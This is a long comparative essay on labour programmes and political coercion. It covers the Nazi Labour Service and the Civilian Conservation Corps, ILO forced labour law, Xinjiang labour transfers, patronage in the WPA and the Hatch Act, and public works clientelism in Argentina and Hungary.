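A camp usually held between 150 and 200 men in wooden barracks, often far from a town. In summer the men got up at about five, exercised, made their beds to a set pattern and stood on parade while the leaders raised the flag. They then marched or cycled to the site and spent six or seven hours draining a moor, clearing a forest or digging ditches, mostly by hand. After a midday meal and a rest, they had sport, drill and political lessons, then songs or a talk in the evening, with lights out at about ten. They had almost no unsupervised time. They sent little money home, since their pay of 25 pfennigs barely covered cigarettes and stamps.

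The political lessons covered subjects such as race, the peasantry and the injustice of Versailles. The men drilled with spades, which they polished and shouldered like rifles. The rally account describes 45,000 of them marching past Hitler with shining shovels. They vowed in chorus that their whole lives would be labour service "for you and for our Germany", and sang of burying troublemakers deep in the sand. Hierl assured Hitler that these were not "unhappy men working under compulsion". Since the men could not lawfully stay at home, neither their vows and songs nor Hierl's assurance is evidence that they consented.

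In the rally account, Hierl called the service forever bound to Hitler and the Nazi movement, and Hitler described it as a bridge that carried young men into the army. The next day Hitler promoted Hierl to the party's highest rank below his own.

The 1935 law barred people of "non-Aryan" descent and those married to them. Since the regime presented the service as an honourable duty to the nation, excluding Jews marked them as not belonging to it. But Jews were not exempt from forced work. In December 1938 Syrup, who had once paid for the volunteers' camps and still headed the employment office, ordered local offices to put unemployed Jews who were fit for work into segregated labour gangs. Many were unemployed because the regime had driven them out of their jobs and businesses.

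### The Civilian Conservation Corps

Congress created the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) in March 1933, within weeks of Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration. Its camps resembled the German ones closely enough to alarm some Americans. William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, told Congress that the plan smacked of fascism. He objected to Army control and to the wage of a dollar a day. Roosevelt responded by choosing a trade unionist, Robert Fechner, as director.

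| | Reich Labour Service after 1935 | Civilian Conservation Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Men aged 18 to 25, by law; young women from 1939 | Unmarried, unemployed male citizens, mostly 17 to 25, who applied |
| Term | Six months | Six months, renewable up to two years |
| Command | The service's own Nazi-led officers | Army officers in camp; civilian agencies on the work site |
| Cost of leaving early | Arrest or prosecution | Discharge and the end of payments to the family |
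| Lessons | Compulsory Nazi instruction | School and trade subjects, compulsory from 1937 |
| Military training | Spade drill from the start | None until 1941 |
| Race | Law excluded Jews | Law forbade discrimination; officials segregated Black members |

The Labor Department recruited men for the Civilian Conservation Corps through local relief agencies, the Army transported and housed them, and the Agriculture and Interior departments planned most of the work. No single department therefore controlled a member's admission, camp life and daily job. Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024) describe the terms in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*. Recruiters gave preference to needier families and assigned men to camps without asking where they wanted to go. Members worked 40 hours a week, planting forests, building parks and repairing Dust Bowl damage. The government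 provided food, uniforms, housing and medical care, and sent $25 of the $30 monthly wage to a relative.

Those payments gave camp commanders some leverage, because a man's parents lost far more money than he did if he was discharged. But members remained civilians, so commanders could not court-martial them. Commanders could assign extra duties, dock a few dollars of pay or discharge a man.

In the records that Aizer and colleagues collected from Colorado and New Mexico, 62 per cent of men left the Corps partway through a six-month term. Of these, 21 per cent deserted, or about one in eight of all members. Another 12 per cent had found a job, 12 per cent had a family emergency, and 14.5 per cent were discharged by the government, for instance because their camp was closing. Some deserters were probably homesick and others may have had bad officers, which the discharge forms would not record.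 But because members could go home, the Corps had to keep its camps tolerable enough to hold them, a pressure the German service did not face.

The Corps discriminated against Black men, although its founding law forbade discrimination on grounds of race, colour or creed. Oscar De Priest, then the only Black member of Congress, had secured that clause. Some southern recruiters at first ignored Black applicants. A few camps outside the South were mixed, but in July 1935 Fechner ordered segregation and argued that it did not amount to discrimination. Officials also limited Black enrolment to roughly the Black share of the population, although unemployment was much higher among Black people. About 200,000 Black men served, almost all under white officers. The Bureau of Indian Affairs ran a separate programme for Native Americans on reservations.

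### Longer lives, but no quick return to work

Three million men served in the Corps. Aizer and colleagues digitised the records of about 25,000 members in the two states and matched them to the 1940 census, wartime enlistment files, Social Security earnings and death records, which let them follow some members to the end of their lives. They had no suitable group of men who had never joined, so they compared members who stayed longer with members who left sooner.

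Each additional year in the Corps was associated with about one more year of life (margin of error about 0.5 to 1.4 years) and 5.2 per cent higher lifetime earnings (2.3 to 8.1 per cent). Longer service was also associated with greater height, slightly more schooling and fewer disability claims. Yet in the 1940 census, men who had served longer were no more likely to have jobs and earned no more than others. The difference in survival appeared only after age 55.

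Men who stayed longer may have been healthier or more determined, and so would have lived longer anyway. Aizer and colleagues checked this in several ways. One check used men whom the government discharged when camps closed, since their short service had little to do with their character. The result for lifespan was similar, but too imprecise to be conclusive alone. Another used a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern residential training programme modelled on the CCC. They subtracted the schooling gain predicted from the trial from the schooling CCC members obtained, which left a rough measure of hidden traits such as ambition. If those traits explained the longer lives, accounting for this measure should have shrunk the estimated effect of time served, but the effect barely changed.

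The check rests on the assumption that a programme of the 1990s had the same effect on schooling as the CCC. A second version assumes instead that the same kinds of men stayed longer in both programmes, and gives almost the same answer. Neither can rule out a hidden difference that affects old age but not schooling. The sample was also poorer than the Corps as a whole, and about 45 per cent Hispanic, so regular meals may have helped these men more than others.

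*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a survey of what research on employment implies for an economy with advanced AI, cites the study's estimate of a 4.6 per cent gain in lifetime earnings. That estimate is for the average member, who served about ten months, while the 5.2 per cent estimate is for a full year of service. The survey also says that the study included a randomised experiment with Job Corps, but Aizer and colleagues reused data from a trial that began in 1994. They did not randomise anyone into the CCC.

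The gains were also small compared with the damage from the Depression. Aizer and colleagues roughly calculate that entering the labour market then reduced a young man's lifetime income by about 26 per cent and shortened his life by 3.4 years. Even on their most favourable estimates, he would have needed three and a half years in the Corps to make up that loss, and the limit was two. They think food, medical care, schooling and moves to healthier, richer places account for much of the benefit. All of these can be provided without conscription, and most without a camp.

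### Which differences came from design, and which from the regime

The historian Kiran Klaus Patel made the most systematic comparison of the German and American services in *Soldiers of Labor* (2005). He found striking similarities between them, and showed that each influenced the other and that Roosevelt took a personal interest in the German one. Both services grew out of efforts to relieve unemployment. They took young men to remote camps, put them in uniform, kept them under orders day and night and praised manual work for building character. Patel also describes the German service's use in propaganda and its eventual participation in the Nazi war of extermination.

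Given these similarities, a camp's routine is a poor guide to how much political control it involves. A visitor who saw uniformed young men marching to a forest at seven in the morning could not have told from that alone whether they were free to leave.

Bulgaria helps to separate the effects of compulsion from those of Nazism, because its labour service had conscripts, uniforms, drill and an oath without a Nazi government. Compulsion alone explains why workers had no wages and no right to leave, but not Germany's racial theory or cult of a leader. The Bulgarian oath was to king and country, and Stancioff mentions no political lessons beyond plenty of patriotism, although as a diplomat's daughter she might have left them out.

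A second comparison is between the German service before and after Hitler took power in 1933. The earlier service had voluntary entry, short terms and competing providers, all features a designer would choose to protect participants. Hitler's government removed the competing providers within months and voluntary entry within about two years. These features did not protect anyone once the government faced no independent parliament, courts or press. Funding from several sources might have slowed the takeover, but probably not by much, since the regime crushed the trade unions themselves in May 1933.

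American institutions limited political control of the Corps, but they did not always benefit its members. The Army's control of the camps was a risk, and the Corps did bring men closer to the military. Aizer and colleagues were 12 per cent more likely to find a man in wartime enlistment records for each additional year he had spent in the Corps. However, Roosevelt's government did not have the Army teach party doctrine, and it faced a press, unions and a Congress that could refuse money, as Congress did when it closed the Corps in 1942. The law banned racial discrimination in the Corps from the first day, but Fechner could ignore the ban because southern Democrats dominated key committees in Congress and most Black southerners could not vote.

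Design explains some of the difference. The right to leave mattered in practice to thousands of men in Colorado and New Mexico, and it did not require their officers to be especially virtuous. Splitting recruitment, camp life and work among departments also made it harder for one official to use all three against a member. Both safeguards depended on other institutions being able to make the government follow its own rules.

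### The 1957 ban on forced labour for political or economic ends

The International Labour Organisation's 1930 convention left governments room to present labour service as a civic duty. In 1957 its members adopted a second treaty, the Abolition of Forced Labour Convention, which looks at the state's purpose. As the ILO survey of the two treaties sets out, a state may not compel people to work in order to:

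- coerce or educate them politically, or punish them for their political views;
- mobilise a workforce for economic development;
- keep workers disciplined;
- punish people who have gone on strike;
- discriminate by race, social position, nationality or religion.

Germany's labour service would have violated the 1957 convention's ban on forced labour for political education, and the work gangs of unemployed Jews would have violated its ban on forced labour as discrimination. Bulgaria's service would have violated the ban on mobilising forced labour for economic development, even if the recruits were cheerful. The same rule would bar a government from conscripting people who had lost office jobs to AI to build power lines. The CCC's work would have been lawful, because its members had applied and could leave. The United States has ratified the 1957 convention but not the 1930 one.

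### The dispute over labour transfers in Xinjiang

China ratified both conventions in August 2022, during an argument about Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Human Trafficking Search's *China ratifies the two ILO Fundamental Conventions on forced labour* quotes China's ambassador as saying at the time that the country "consistently opposes forced labour".

*Written Testimony of Dr. Adrian Zenz* (2024), a submission to the US Congress, distinguishes two programmes. One placed people from Xinjiang's re-education camps in work. The other, "Poverty Alleviation Through Labor Transfer", moves rural people who are not in detention from farming into factory or service jobs. Zenz, a leading critic of the policy, regards both as coercive. The second programme is more relevant here because the state presents it as help for people with too little work.

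*Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, 2026) puts labour transfers at 3.03 million in 2022 and a record 3.4 million by 2025. The earlier figure is in "person-times", so it can count one worker more than once. The coalition alleges that officials monitor several hundred thousand households through an early-warning system for unemployment, and use it to stop transferred workers from leaving. It also cites testimony by a former police officer, Zhang Yabo, that armed escorts took workers to cotton fields and that the authorities confiscated identity documents. The coalition reports that ILO experts found in February 2026 that compulsory labour in the region "appears to specifically target ethnic and religious minorities", wording that matches the convention's ban on discrimination. According to *UN experts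 alarmed by China forced labour allegations*, United Nations experts said in January 2026 that the coercion was in many cases so severe that it might amount to enslavement.

The Chinese government rejects all of this. Xinhua's *China's ethnic law protects rights of cross-regional employees, entrepreneurs* (2026) quotes Chen Ruifeng, the head of the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, calling the claims "utterly absurd and laughable". Chen says that people from Xinjiang who work elsewhere register voluntarily, to improve their families' lives and gain skills, and credits the government's employment policy with a rise in rural incomes of 8.1 per cent a year over five years. CNA's *China's Commerce Ministry denies US accusation of forced labour in Xinjiang* (2026) reports that in August the ministry also denied an American accusation of forced labour and called the region stable and prosperous.

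The two sides seem to roughly agree on the numbers. Chen counts 16.1 million outbound work trips by farm labourers in five years, or about 3.2 million a year, which is close to the coalition's figures if both measure the same movements. They disagree about whether workers consented, and neither higher incomes nor a signed registration form can settle that question. A person may gain from a job and still have had no safe way to refuse it. In 2022 the UN human rights office doubted that the placements could be fully voluntary, partly because the government's own documents linked labour transfers to preventing "religious extremism". If officials treat refusal as a sign of extremism, and people have seen neighbours disappear into camps, workers can be coerced without an explicit threat.

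Independent investigators could test whether transferred workers are free to stay at home by interviewing them in private, checking whether those who quit came to any harm, and looking at how many people declined a transfer. China has made such work harder. According to the coalition, decrees of March and April 2026 restrict unapproved supply-chain investigations inside the country, and a new regional secrets law limits the movements of former officials. The coalition is a campaigning body, and much of its evidence comes from documents and from people who have left. But if the workers really were free to stay at home, the government would have a good deal to gain from letting outsiders interview them.

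## Who chose the workers: relief jobs and votes in the New Deal

Unemployed Americans could legally refuse work from the New Deal's relief agencies, and anyone who found a better job could leave. Most could not find one, so the officials who decided which families got relief jobs had a good deal of power over them. From 1933 the federal government paid for most work relief, and in 1935 it took over much of the control from the states.

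### State control, 1933 to 1935

Before the New Deal, relief was run locally, in many cities by a political machine, a party organisation that gave out jobs, goods and favours in return for votes. Wallis and colleagues quote a 1940 history of relief that describes merchants collecting the allowances of dead customers, and people on relief voting solidly for the officials who paid them. Social workers distrusted city halls so much that private charities often distributed public money.

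Harry Hopkins, who ran the Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA), knew this, but in the summer of 1933 he had to get money to millions of families quickly, and only the existing local relief offices could do it. These offices investigated each family, decided how much it needed and recommended work projects. Hopkins tried to limit patronage by bypassing Congress and letting governors, including Republicans, choose the state administrators (Ternullo and Shachter 2024, *Old Patronage during the New Deal*).

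FERA grants became state property on arrival, so Hopkins had few ways to discipline a state that misused them. He could refuse the next grant, but that hurt the unemployed more than the governor. He did withhold money from Colorado and Missouri until their legislatures contributed to the cost of relief. State and local governments' share of that cost ranged from 62 per cent in Rhode Island to 5.4 per cent in Alabama.

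Hopkins could also take over a state's relief administration, and did so in six states.

| State | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | February 1934 | The governor would not apply for money unless he controlled its distribution |
| North Dakota | March 1934 | Charges that relief staff had to contribute to a political fund |
| Massachusetts (work relief only) | March 1934 | State law required officials to distribute grants by population, not need |
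| Ohio | March 1935 | Dispute over the state's share of the cost, with evidence of political interference |
| Louisiana | April 1935 | Long dispute with the governor over the use of funds |
| Georgia | April 1935 | Long dispute with the governor over the use of funds |

In North Dakota a jury convicted Governor William Langer of extorting money from federal employees, though an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Roosevelt justified the takeover in Ohio, whose governor was a fellow Democrat, by writing that he would not let people on relief become victims of "either corruption or political chicanery". The last two takeovers, in Louisiana and Georgia, look more politically motivated. Louisiana's governor was an ally of Huey Long and Georgia's was Eugene Talmadge, and both Long and Talmadge were enemies of the president. In 1934 Senator William McAdoo asked Hopkins to take over relief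 in California, where a rival Democratic faction was running it.

Washington paid workers directly under the Civil Works Administration, Hopkins's emergency jobs programme of the winter of 1933–34, but this did not keep local politics out. Most of the programme's staff were state and local employees whom it had temporarily put on its payroll. Ternullo and Shachter report that the head office received thousands of letters alleging political favouritism. Lorena Hickok, a journalist whom Hopkins sent around the country, found Florida's programme "chock full of politics and petty graft" and thought Tampa was the worst place. Some members of Tampa's party organisation had ties to the Ku Klux Klan, so its control of relief probably affected Black applicants in particular.

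### How a person got a WPA job

In 1935 Congress gave Roosevelt $4.8 billion to spend on relief for the unemployed largely as he chose. He used much of it to create the WPA, again under Hopkins. The WPA's administrative staff worked for the federal government, and its money stayed under federal control until it was spent.

The WPA first set a quota of jobs for each state. A city, county or other public body then proposed a project and usually paid part of the cost. The state WPA office sent the proposal to Washington for approval. Meanwhile the local relief office investigated families and referred those in need to the WPA, which assigned one member of each family to a project. People usually could not get a relief job without that referral. The local relief staff were often the same people who had chosen recipients under FERA.

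Hopkins several times asked Congress for money to pay local offices for making referrals, which would have let him put pressure on a corrupt office by withholding payment. The House removed the provision every time. Wallis and colleagues compared the House and Senate versions of the main relief bills and found 18 differences over administrative control. In 17 of them, the House preferred local control or the Senate preferred state control, which suited the politicians their members depended on.

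Senators also gained the right to confirm the WPA's state and regional administrators, and anyone in the agency earning more than $5,000 a year. These administrators endorsed projects, decided how many workers each needed and chose supervisors. Hopkins avoided some confirmation votes by keeping on administrators from FERA. Elsewhere, local bosses had influence through their senators. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, consulted Tom Pendergast, the boss of Kansas City, before recommending a work relief director.

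Supervisory and administrative jobs did not require a referral, so they were the easiest to hand out as favours. But party connections could also help ordinary applicants. In 1936 TIME printed a letter from a high federal official to a man in Boone, North Carolina, who wanted help with the local WPA. The official offered to take up his case if he first got a recommendation from the county's Democratic chairman or a senator's campaign manager.

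Congress left Senate confirmation out of the 1938 relief act, apparently by accident, and restored it in 1939. Clifton Woodrum, a Virginia Democrat who had turned against much of the New Deal, objected that confirmation would "throw the WPA right square into the middle of local politics".

Washington had its own discretion in setting each state's quota of WPA workers. Critics noticed that the WPA took on many more workers in key states in September and October of 1936 and 1938, just before elections. Administrators gave Congress several explanations of how they set the numbers. In 1940 the head of the WPA described a formula that gave 40 per cent weight to population, 40 per cent to unemployment and 20 per cent to the agency's own judgement. Two years later senior officials told Donald Howard, who was writing a study of the WPA, that they were not using the formula.

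### The 1938 scandal

The worst publicity came from Kentucky, where Alben Barkley, the Democratic leader in the Senate, faced a primary challenge from Governor A. B. "Happy" Chandler. Each man accused the other of using government resources to buy votes (Myers 2018, *To prevent pernicious political activities*). Barkley had the support of the Roosevelt administration, which ran the WPA, and Chandler, as governor, had the state payroll.

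Senator Carl Hatch, a New Mexico Democrat, had already proposed a curb on politics in the WPA. According to TIME, the administration's supporters reduced it to an inquiry under a vague resolution that did not mention the WPA or relief. The inquiry's committee, led by Morris Sheppard of Texas, still collected more than 100 affidavits in Kentucky. TIME reported that the committee told Hopkins someone had checked the party affiliation of every WPA worker in Russell and Pulaski counties. Supervisors could use that information to choose which workers to threaten.

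*Senator Carl Hatch and The Hatch Act of 1939* (Porter, 1973) summarises the committee's findings. Kentucky's WPA employees had given $24,000 to Barkley's campaign after Democratic officials asked them directly for money. In Tennessee, relief workers and civil servants had donated substantial sums to another Democratic senator, allegedly under intimidation. In Pennsylvania, letters bearing Senator Joseph Guffey's name had asked for contributions, and WPA officials had told workers to change their registration from Republican to Democratic or lose their jobs. Separately, a federal grand jury in New Mexico indicted 73 people in what TIME's *Too Apparent . . . too Many* called the hottest WPA political scandal of the year, but only five were convicted.

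The WPA published its reply to the Pennsylvania charges on 7 November, the day before the midterm elections. In the Works Progress Administration's *Williams Reports Review of Sheppard Committee Findings* (1938), Aubrey Williams, Hopkins's deputy, denied that any WPA employee had coerced anyone. A Republican campaign manager had named 23 people who he said had been pressured to change their registration. Williams found that only four had ever been on the WPA's payroll, and that all four had kept their jobs and their old registration. A truck driver in another county said that a WPA foreman had sent drivers to a man who collected party contributions. Investigators questioned the other available drivers, and none supported the story.

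The reply weakens the specific charges about registration but is less reassuring about contributions. The man accused of collecting money from the truck drivers was a garage inspector for the state of Pennsylvania, and Williams argued that the WPA had no control over him. Williams also acknowledged that truck owners had received notices from a political organisation saying it expected contributions, though he found no evidence that anyone had paid. A worker who gets such a notice cannot easily tell whether the sender has connections in the WPA office. Drivers also had a reason to say nothing when their own employer questioned them.

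Williams was poorly placed to defend the agency's neutrality, since he had recently urged relief workers to keep their friends in power. The committee's 65-page final report was mild. According to TIME's *Sheppard Report*, the committee found "unjustifiable political activity" in several states but did not attack Hopkins's administration of the WPA.

### Did the money follow votes?

Economists have looked for political favouritism in the spending records because scandals do not show how common it was. Roosevelt described his aims as relief, recovery and reform. If these aims guided spending, more money should have gone to places with high unemployment, deep slumps and low incomes.

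In 1974 the economic historian Gavin Wright tested whether politics shaped New Deal spending by comparing grants across the 48 states. *Can the New Deal's Three R's Be Rehabilitated?* (Fishback, Kantor and Wallis, 2002) explains that he built an index of how useful each state was to a president seeking re-election, based on its electoral votes, its long-term support for Democrats and how much that support varied. Wright concluded that politics dominated the distribution of money, while the goals of relief, recovery and reform made almost no statistical difference.

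Wright's comparison had two weaknesses. It added together programmes with very different purposes, so road grants to sparsely populated western states counted the same as wages for the unemployed. It also treated each state as a unit, although governors and mayors competed within states. Fishback and colleagues instead examined each programme separately across 3,060 counties from 1933 to 1939. They allowed for statewide differences, such as a governor's dislike of the New Deal.

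Their results are more favourable to the relief programmes. A county with 10 per cent more unemployment than another received about 2.5 per cent more WPA money per head and 1 per cent more FERA money, other things equal. Relief also went disproportionately to counties with low retail sales, which they used as a proxy for income. Politics still had some influence, since both agencies spent more where voters had swung to Roosevelt in 1932. Other things equal, the WPA spent slightly less per head in counties with larger Black populations.

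To see what national control changed, Wallis and colleagues compared how FERA and the WPA divided money among counties within each state. They measured every variable in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.28 for unemployment means that a county with unemployment one standard deviation above its state's average received 0.28 standard deviations more relief money per head.

| County characteristic | FERA | WPA | Change |
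|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1930 | 0.227 | 0.282 | +0.055 |
| Share of population in urban areas | 0.125 | 0.216 | +0.091 |
| Growth in retail sales, 1929–33 | −0.130 | −0.016 | +0.114 |
| Variability of the Democratic vote, 1896–1932 | 0.030 | −0.034 | −0.064 |
| Turnout in 1932 | 0.078 | 0.048 | −0.030 |
| Swing to Roosevelt in 1932 | 0.056 | 0.048 | −0.008 |

Wallis and colleagues conclude that national control made spending more responsive to need and less responsive to politics. The first three changes and the change for vote variability are unlikely to be due to chance, while the change for turnout is borderline. But one of these changes conflicts with the conclusion about need, because FERA gave more money to counties where retail sales had fallen furthest and the WPA largely stopped doing so. Counties that swung to Roosevelt were rewarded about as much as before, so there is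 little sign that the president gave up his own advantage when he took control from the governors. The coefficients are also small, and all the variables together account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in WPA money within states.

National control didn't guarantee neutral spending at the Public Works Administration (PWA), a separate agency that built dams, bridges and other large projects. Its head, Harold Ickes, had a reputation for ignoring politics, even among senators who disliked federal subsidies. Yet Fishback and colleagues found that spending on projects proposed by federal agencies, over which the administration had most control, was highly sensitive to votes. A 1 per cent increase in the variability of a county's vote was associated with about 2.5 per cent more money for these projects, although some of the political estimates were imprecise. Spending on projects proposed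 by state and local governments was much less sensitive.

These studies measure money per county, so they cannot show whether relief offices hired the neediest families or those with party connections.

### Why pressure produced so few votes

Historians have long credited city bosses with turning relief jobs into votes for Roosevelt. Ternullo and Shachter tested this claim in the counties containing the 100 largest American cities. They used earlier histories to identify 16 places with a Democratic machine, including Chicago, Pittsburgh, Memphis and Jersey City.

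In the 77 cities with yearly records, work relief spending grew by almost $2 a head more in cities run by political machines than in others between 1933 and 1936. The difference could have been due to chance, and it had reversed by 1940. Across counties, unemployment was the strongest predictor of spending, although counties with close elections also received more.

They then compared changes in the Democratic vote between 1932 and 1940 in machine and other counties, in states with similar increases in work relief. Roosevelt's vote did not rise more in machine counties, and the estimated difference was slightly negative. But in states with an average increase in relief between 1932 and 1936, the vote share of Democratic Senate candidates rose about 4 percentage points more in machine counties than in others. The margin of error runs from just above zero to almost twice that estimate, and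 the result weakens when the model allows each state its own trend.

As a further check, Ternullo and Shachter built artificial comparisons for Chicago and Pittsburgh. Each was a weighted average of non-machine counties that resembled the city before 1936 in population, relief spending and presidential votes. Both cities gave Roosevelt a smaller share of the vote in 1936 and 1940 than their comparisons did. Ternullo and Shachter had only two earlier presidential elections to match, so this is supporting evidence at best.

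Ternullo and Shachter suggest that senators were the bosses' long-standing patrons, while Roosevelt was an outsider who had publicly condemned graft. Senators also chose the WPA's administrators, so bosses had a practical reason to please them. It may also matter that voters already had strong opinions about Roosevelt and precinct workers could more easily influence a choice between two less familiar names.

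None of this contradicts the affidavits from Kentucky. Barkley and Chandler were both Democrats competing in a primary, so a study of the Democratic share of the vote in general elections could not detect pressure to choose between them. Russell and Pulaski counties were also rural, while Ternullo and Shachter studied big cities. Ternullo and Shachter tested whether machines did better than other local parties with the same relief money. If relief won votes for Roosevelt equally in counties with and without machines, their comparison would show no difference.

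The secret ballot probably explains much of the rest. As the leverage model implies, it protected votes but not contributions, so a worker could contribute money, register as a Democrat and secretly vote Republican.

The possible gain in votes was also small. The WPA averaged about 2.5 million cases a month in 1936, when 45.6 million people voted for president. If officials had got one WPA worker in ten to change sides, Roosevelt's share would have risen by only about half a percentage point, and many WPA workers must have planned to vote for him anyway. Newspaper stories about extortion may have lost him as many votes among people with ordinary jobs.

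However, a labourer who handed over part of a relief wage to keep the job lost money and some freedom, even if Barkley would have won without the contribution.

### Investigators and funding formulas

Roosevelt had his own reasons to stop others from exploiting relief, and his administration tried several remedies, starting with investigation. FERA set up a small inquiry office in October 1934, but the states did most of the investigating because they owned the money. The WPA had an investigation division that reported directly to the administrator in Washington. Its field staff never exceeded 73 agents, not counting those resident in the states.

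Over its life, the division reported on 17,352 cases and upheld the complaint in 8,811 of them. It sent 2,215 to the attorney general for possible prosecution. In the remaining proven cases, the authorities dismissed, demoted or otherwise penalised 4,496 people. When a House subcommittee investigated the WPA in 1940, it found no serious irregularity that the division had not already looked into.

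The division upheld half of its complaints, so it was evidently not just protecting colleagues. But the figures come from the agency itself and combine different offences, most commonly padded payrolls. They do not show how many workers complained about political pressure, or how many of those workers kept their jobs. The division also worked for the administrator whose agency was under attack, which was a particular weakness in election season.

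Funding rules were another remedy. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, federal grants to the states for the elderly, the blind and dependent children matched what each state spent, so a president could not favour particular states. But matching gives more to states that can afford to spend more. Congress also barred the Social Security Board from interfering in the states' choice of staff, which protected patronage there.

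A badly chosen formula can also keep relief from the places that need it most. Massachusetts lost control of its work relief because its law required officials to divide grants by population, even if one town had far more unemployment than another. Federal road grants were allocated by population and land area, and Fishback and colleagues found that the grants went disproportionately to counties where unemployment was lower and retail sales had held up better. A relief formula needs to include unemployment, and the WPA's announced formula did so for only part of each state's quota.

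### The Hatch Act and the mint worker

Hatch responded to the 1938 scandals with a bill to make it illegal to solicit political money from people on relief, or to deny them help because of their politics. It covered outsiders such as Pennsylvania's garage inspector as well as WPA staff. Another clause, which at first attracted little attention, barred federal employees in general from taking an active part in campaigns. According to Porter, Hatch hoped the bill would also weaken a rival Democratic faction in New Mexico, where several relatives of the state's other senator, Dennis Chavez, faced accusations over the WPA.

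In January 1939, Roosevelt asked Congress for penalties against improper political practices in relief. The Senate passed Hatch's bill in April with very little debate because few senators had read all of it. The White House then noticed the broader clause, and its allies delayed the bill in a House committee for weeks.

Opponents in the House argued that the ban violated federal employees' right to free speech. Emanuel Celler of New York added that it would be hard to enforce, because a department head who failed to dismiss an offender would face no penalty. The House still passed the bill by 242 votes to 133. Roosevelt signed it on 2 August, after Hatch assured him that employees could still attend political meetings and make voluntary contributions. A year later Congress extended the restrictions to many state and local employees whose work it helped to fund.

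The clauses on relief workers gave people in a weak position legal grounds to refuse a demand for money. The broader clause also gave employees an excuse to refuse a boss who wanted help with a campaign, but it banned even those who wanted to campaign from doing so. Senators, who still approved the WPA's administrators, remained free to campaign.

Federal employees and their union challenged the broader clause in *United Public Workers v. Mitchell*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. George Poole, a roller at a United States mint, had served as a party ward committeeman outside working hours. On election day, according to the case summary on the legal website Justia, Poole worked at the polls and paid other party workers. No one alleged that Poole had threatened a colleague or received a job as a political reward. Poole admitted the facts, and the law required removal for a violation.

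The court upheld the ban by four votes to three. Justice Stanley Reed wrote for the majority that employees' rights of expression were not absolute (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United Public Workers of America v. Mitchell*). Congress could restrict party work that it reasonably thought harmful to an impartial and efficient public service. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the law muzzled several million citizens and so threatened popular government (Annenberg Classroom, *Hatch Act Upheld; Dissent Says It Violates 17th Amendment*).

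The court refused to rule on the other employees' claims. According to the opinion on FindLaw, they had not broken the law but wanted a declaration of what they were allowed to do. Employees who wanted a court to settle the limits therefore had to risk dismissal first, and cautious people would have stayed out of politics altogether. In 1993 Congress relaxed the rules to let most federal employees campaign in their own time, but still barred them from using their official authority to influence an election.

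## Mayors, brokers and public works in Hungary and Argentina

In 1938, a WPA official who wanted to punish a worker for refusing to change party had to dismiss them, and the worker could then complain to an investigator. A mayor who hires on short contracts can let a worker's contract expire and give the next one to someone else. The mayor has broken no promise, so the worker has very little to put in a complaint.

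For such a contract to bring in votes, a local official must choose the workers, the work must end soon, the official must learn or guess how each worker voted, and renewal must depend on that conclusion. In practice, a secret ballot makes it harder, but not impossible, to learn how someone voted.

### How a party finds out

*Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005), a study of party machines in Argentina, is the standard account of how parties get round the secret ballot. Under "perverse accountability", parties hold voters to account, rather than the other way round, by threatening to punish those who vote for someone else. The party's brokers live among the voters and notice who comes to rallies, who has stopped saying hello and whose cousin is campaigning for the other side. Until 2025, each Argentine party also printed its own ballot papers for national elections, so a broker could hand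 a voter the party's ballot on the way to the polling station.

The model treats the relationship as a repeated game. In a simplified version, a voter mildly prefers the opposition and puts a value of c on not voting for the machine against their conscience. The machine gives the voter a benefit worth b in each electoral term. If the voter backs the opposition, the broker finds out with probability p and cuts off the benefit for good. The voter gives the next term a weight of β, between 0 and 1, relative to this one.

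Someone who always complies gains b − c each term, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − β). Someone who votes for the opposition once keeps all of b this term, but the arrangement continues only if the broker doesn't find out. That choice is worth b + β(1 − p)(b − c)/(1 − β). Complying is therefore better as long as

c ≤ b × βp / (1 − β + βp).

If the broker never detects disloyal votes, the limit is zero and everyone votes as they like. If β is 0.8 and the broker detects one disloyal vote in ten, voters comply whenever c is below 29 per cent of b. If the broker detects half of disloyal votes, the limit rises to 67 per cent. A broker can therefore have a good deal of influence without seeing many ballots. β also depends on whether the voter expects the patron to stay in office, so a machine that looks likely to lose can quickly lose influence over voters.

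Stokes's model implies that a political machine should spend its money on people who mildly oppose it, since loyal supporters would vote for it anyway and firm opponents cost too much to win over. The machine should also do best in small communities, where everyone knows everyone. In Argentine survey data, poorer people and people in smaller places were more likely to receive goods from parties.

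The prediction about loyal supporters is weak, because Peronist sympathisers in the same survey did well out of the Peronist machine. The political scientist Simeon Nichter reanalysed the survey and argued that parties were often rewarding their own supporters for turning out. Anyone standing outside a polling station can see who goes in, so p, the probability of detecting a broken deal, is close to 1 for turnout. Compulsory voting in Argentina leaves fewer supporters to mobilise, but voting in Hungary is voluntary.

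### Hungary's scheme

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010 and began its public works programme the following year. The government cut insurance-based unemployment benefit to a maximum of 90 days. After that, a jobseeker could claim a flat benefit, which since 2012 has been 22,800 forints a month. To keep it, claimants had to accept public works and show at least 30 days of work a year, which in many villages only the mayor could provide. Local councils could add their own conditions, such as keeping a tidy garden.

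The public works wage was roughly 70 per cent of the minimum wage in the early years and is now half of it. In 2025 it was 145,400 forints a month before tax. That is low pay by Hungarian standards but several times the flat benefit, and in the leverage model a participant stands to lose the difference. The Közfoglalkoztatási Helyettes Államtitkárság's *Havi tájékoztató a közfoglalkoztatás alakulásáról* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the government's public works office, reports that 45 per cent of registered jobseekers received no benefit at all in December 2025.

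*Public works in Hungary* (Molnár, Bazsalya and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with officials at ministries, employment offices and public works providers. It describes a system in which the central government divides up the money, the district employment office keeps the register of jobseekers, and the municipality is usually the employer. The mayor can easily override the register. Researchers working with Isabela Mares and Lauren Young on *Conditionality & coercion*, a book on vote-buying and threats in Hungary and Romania, watched one mayor bypass the official procedure and interview applicants in person.

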